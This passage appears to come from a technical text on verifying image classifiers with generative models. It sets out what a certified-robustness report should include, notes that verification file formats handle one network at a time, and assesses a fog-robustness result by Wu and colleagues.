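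- Coverage: the distances from held-out real variants to the nearest decoded image, including the largest ones. The search should use the certified latent set, because a larger set gives distances that are too small.
- Proof: the smallest margin proved, any known value of $L$, and the numbers of images proved, refuted and left undecided.
- Missing conditions: the weather, places and groups of people absent from the data.

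According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the standard file formats for verification can refer to only one network at a time, so researchers have to merge the generator with the classifier. The merged file may not show where the generator, which is part of the specification, ends and the classifier begins.

Wu and colleagues' fog result meets part of this standard. They describe the generator and the source of the simulated fog, and report the latent radius of 0.2 and the number of images certified. To apply the result to other foggy images, a reader would also need to know how many held-out foggy images have codes within that radius, how closely the decoder reproduces them, and by what margin the classifier was right.
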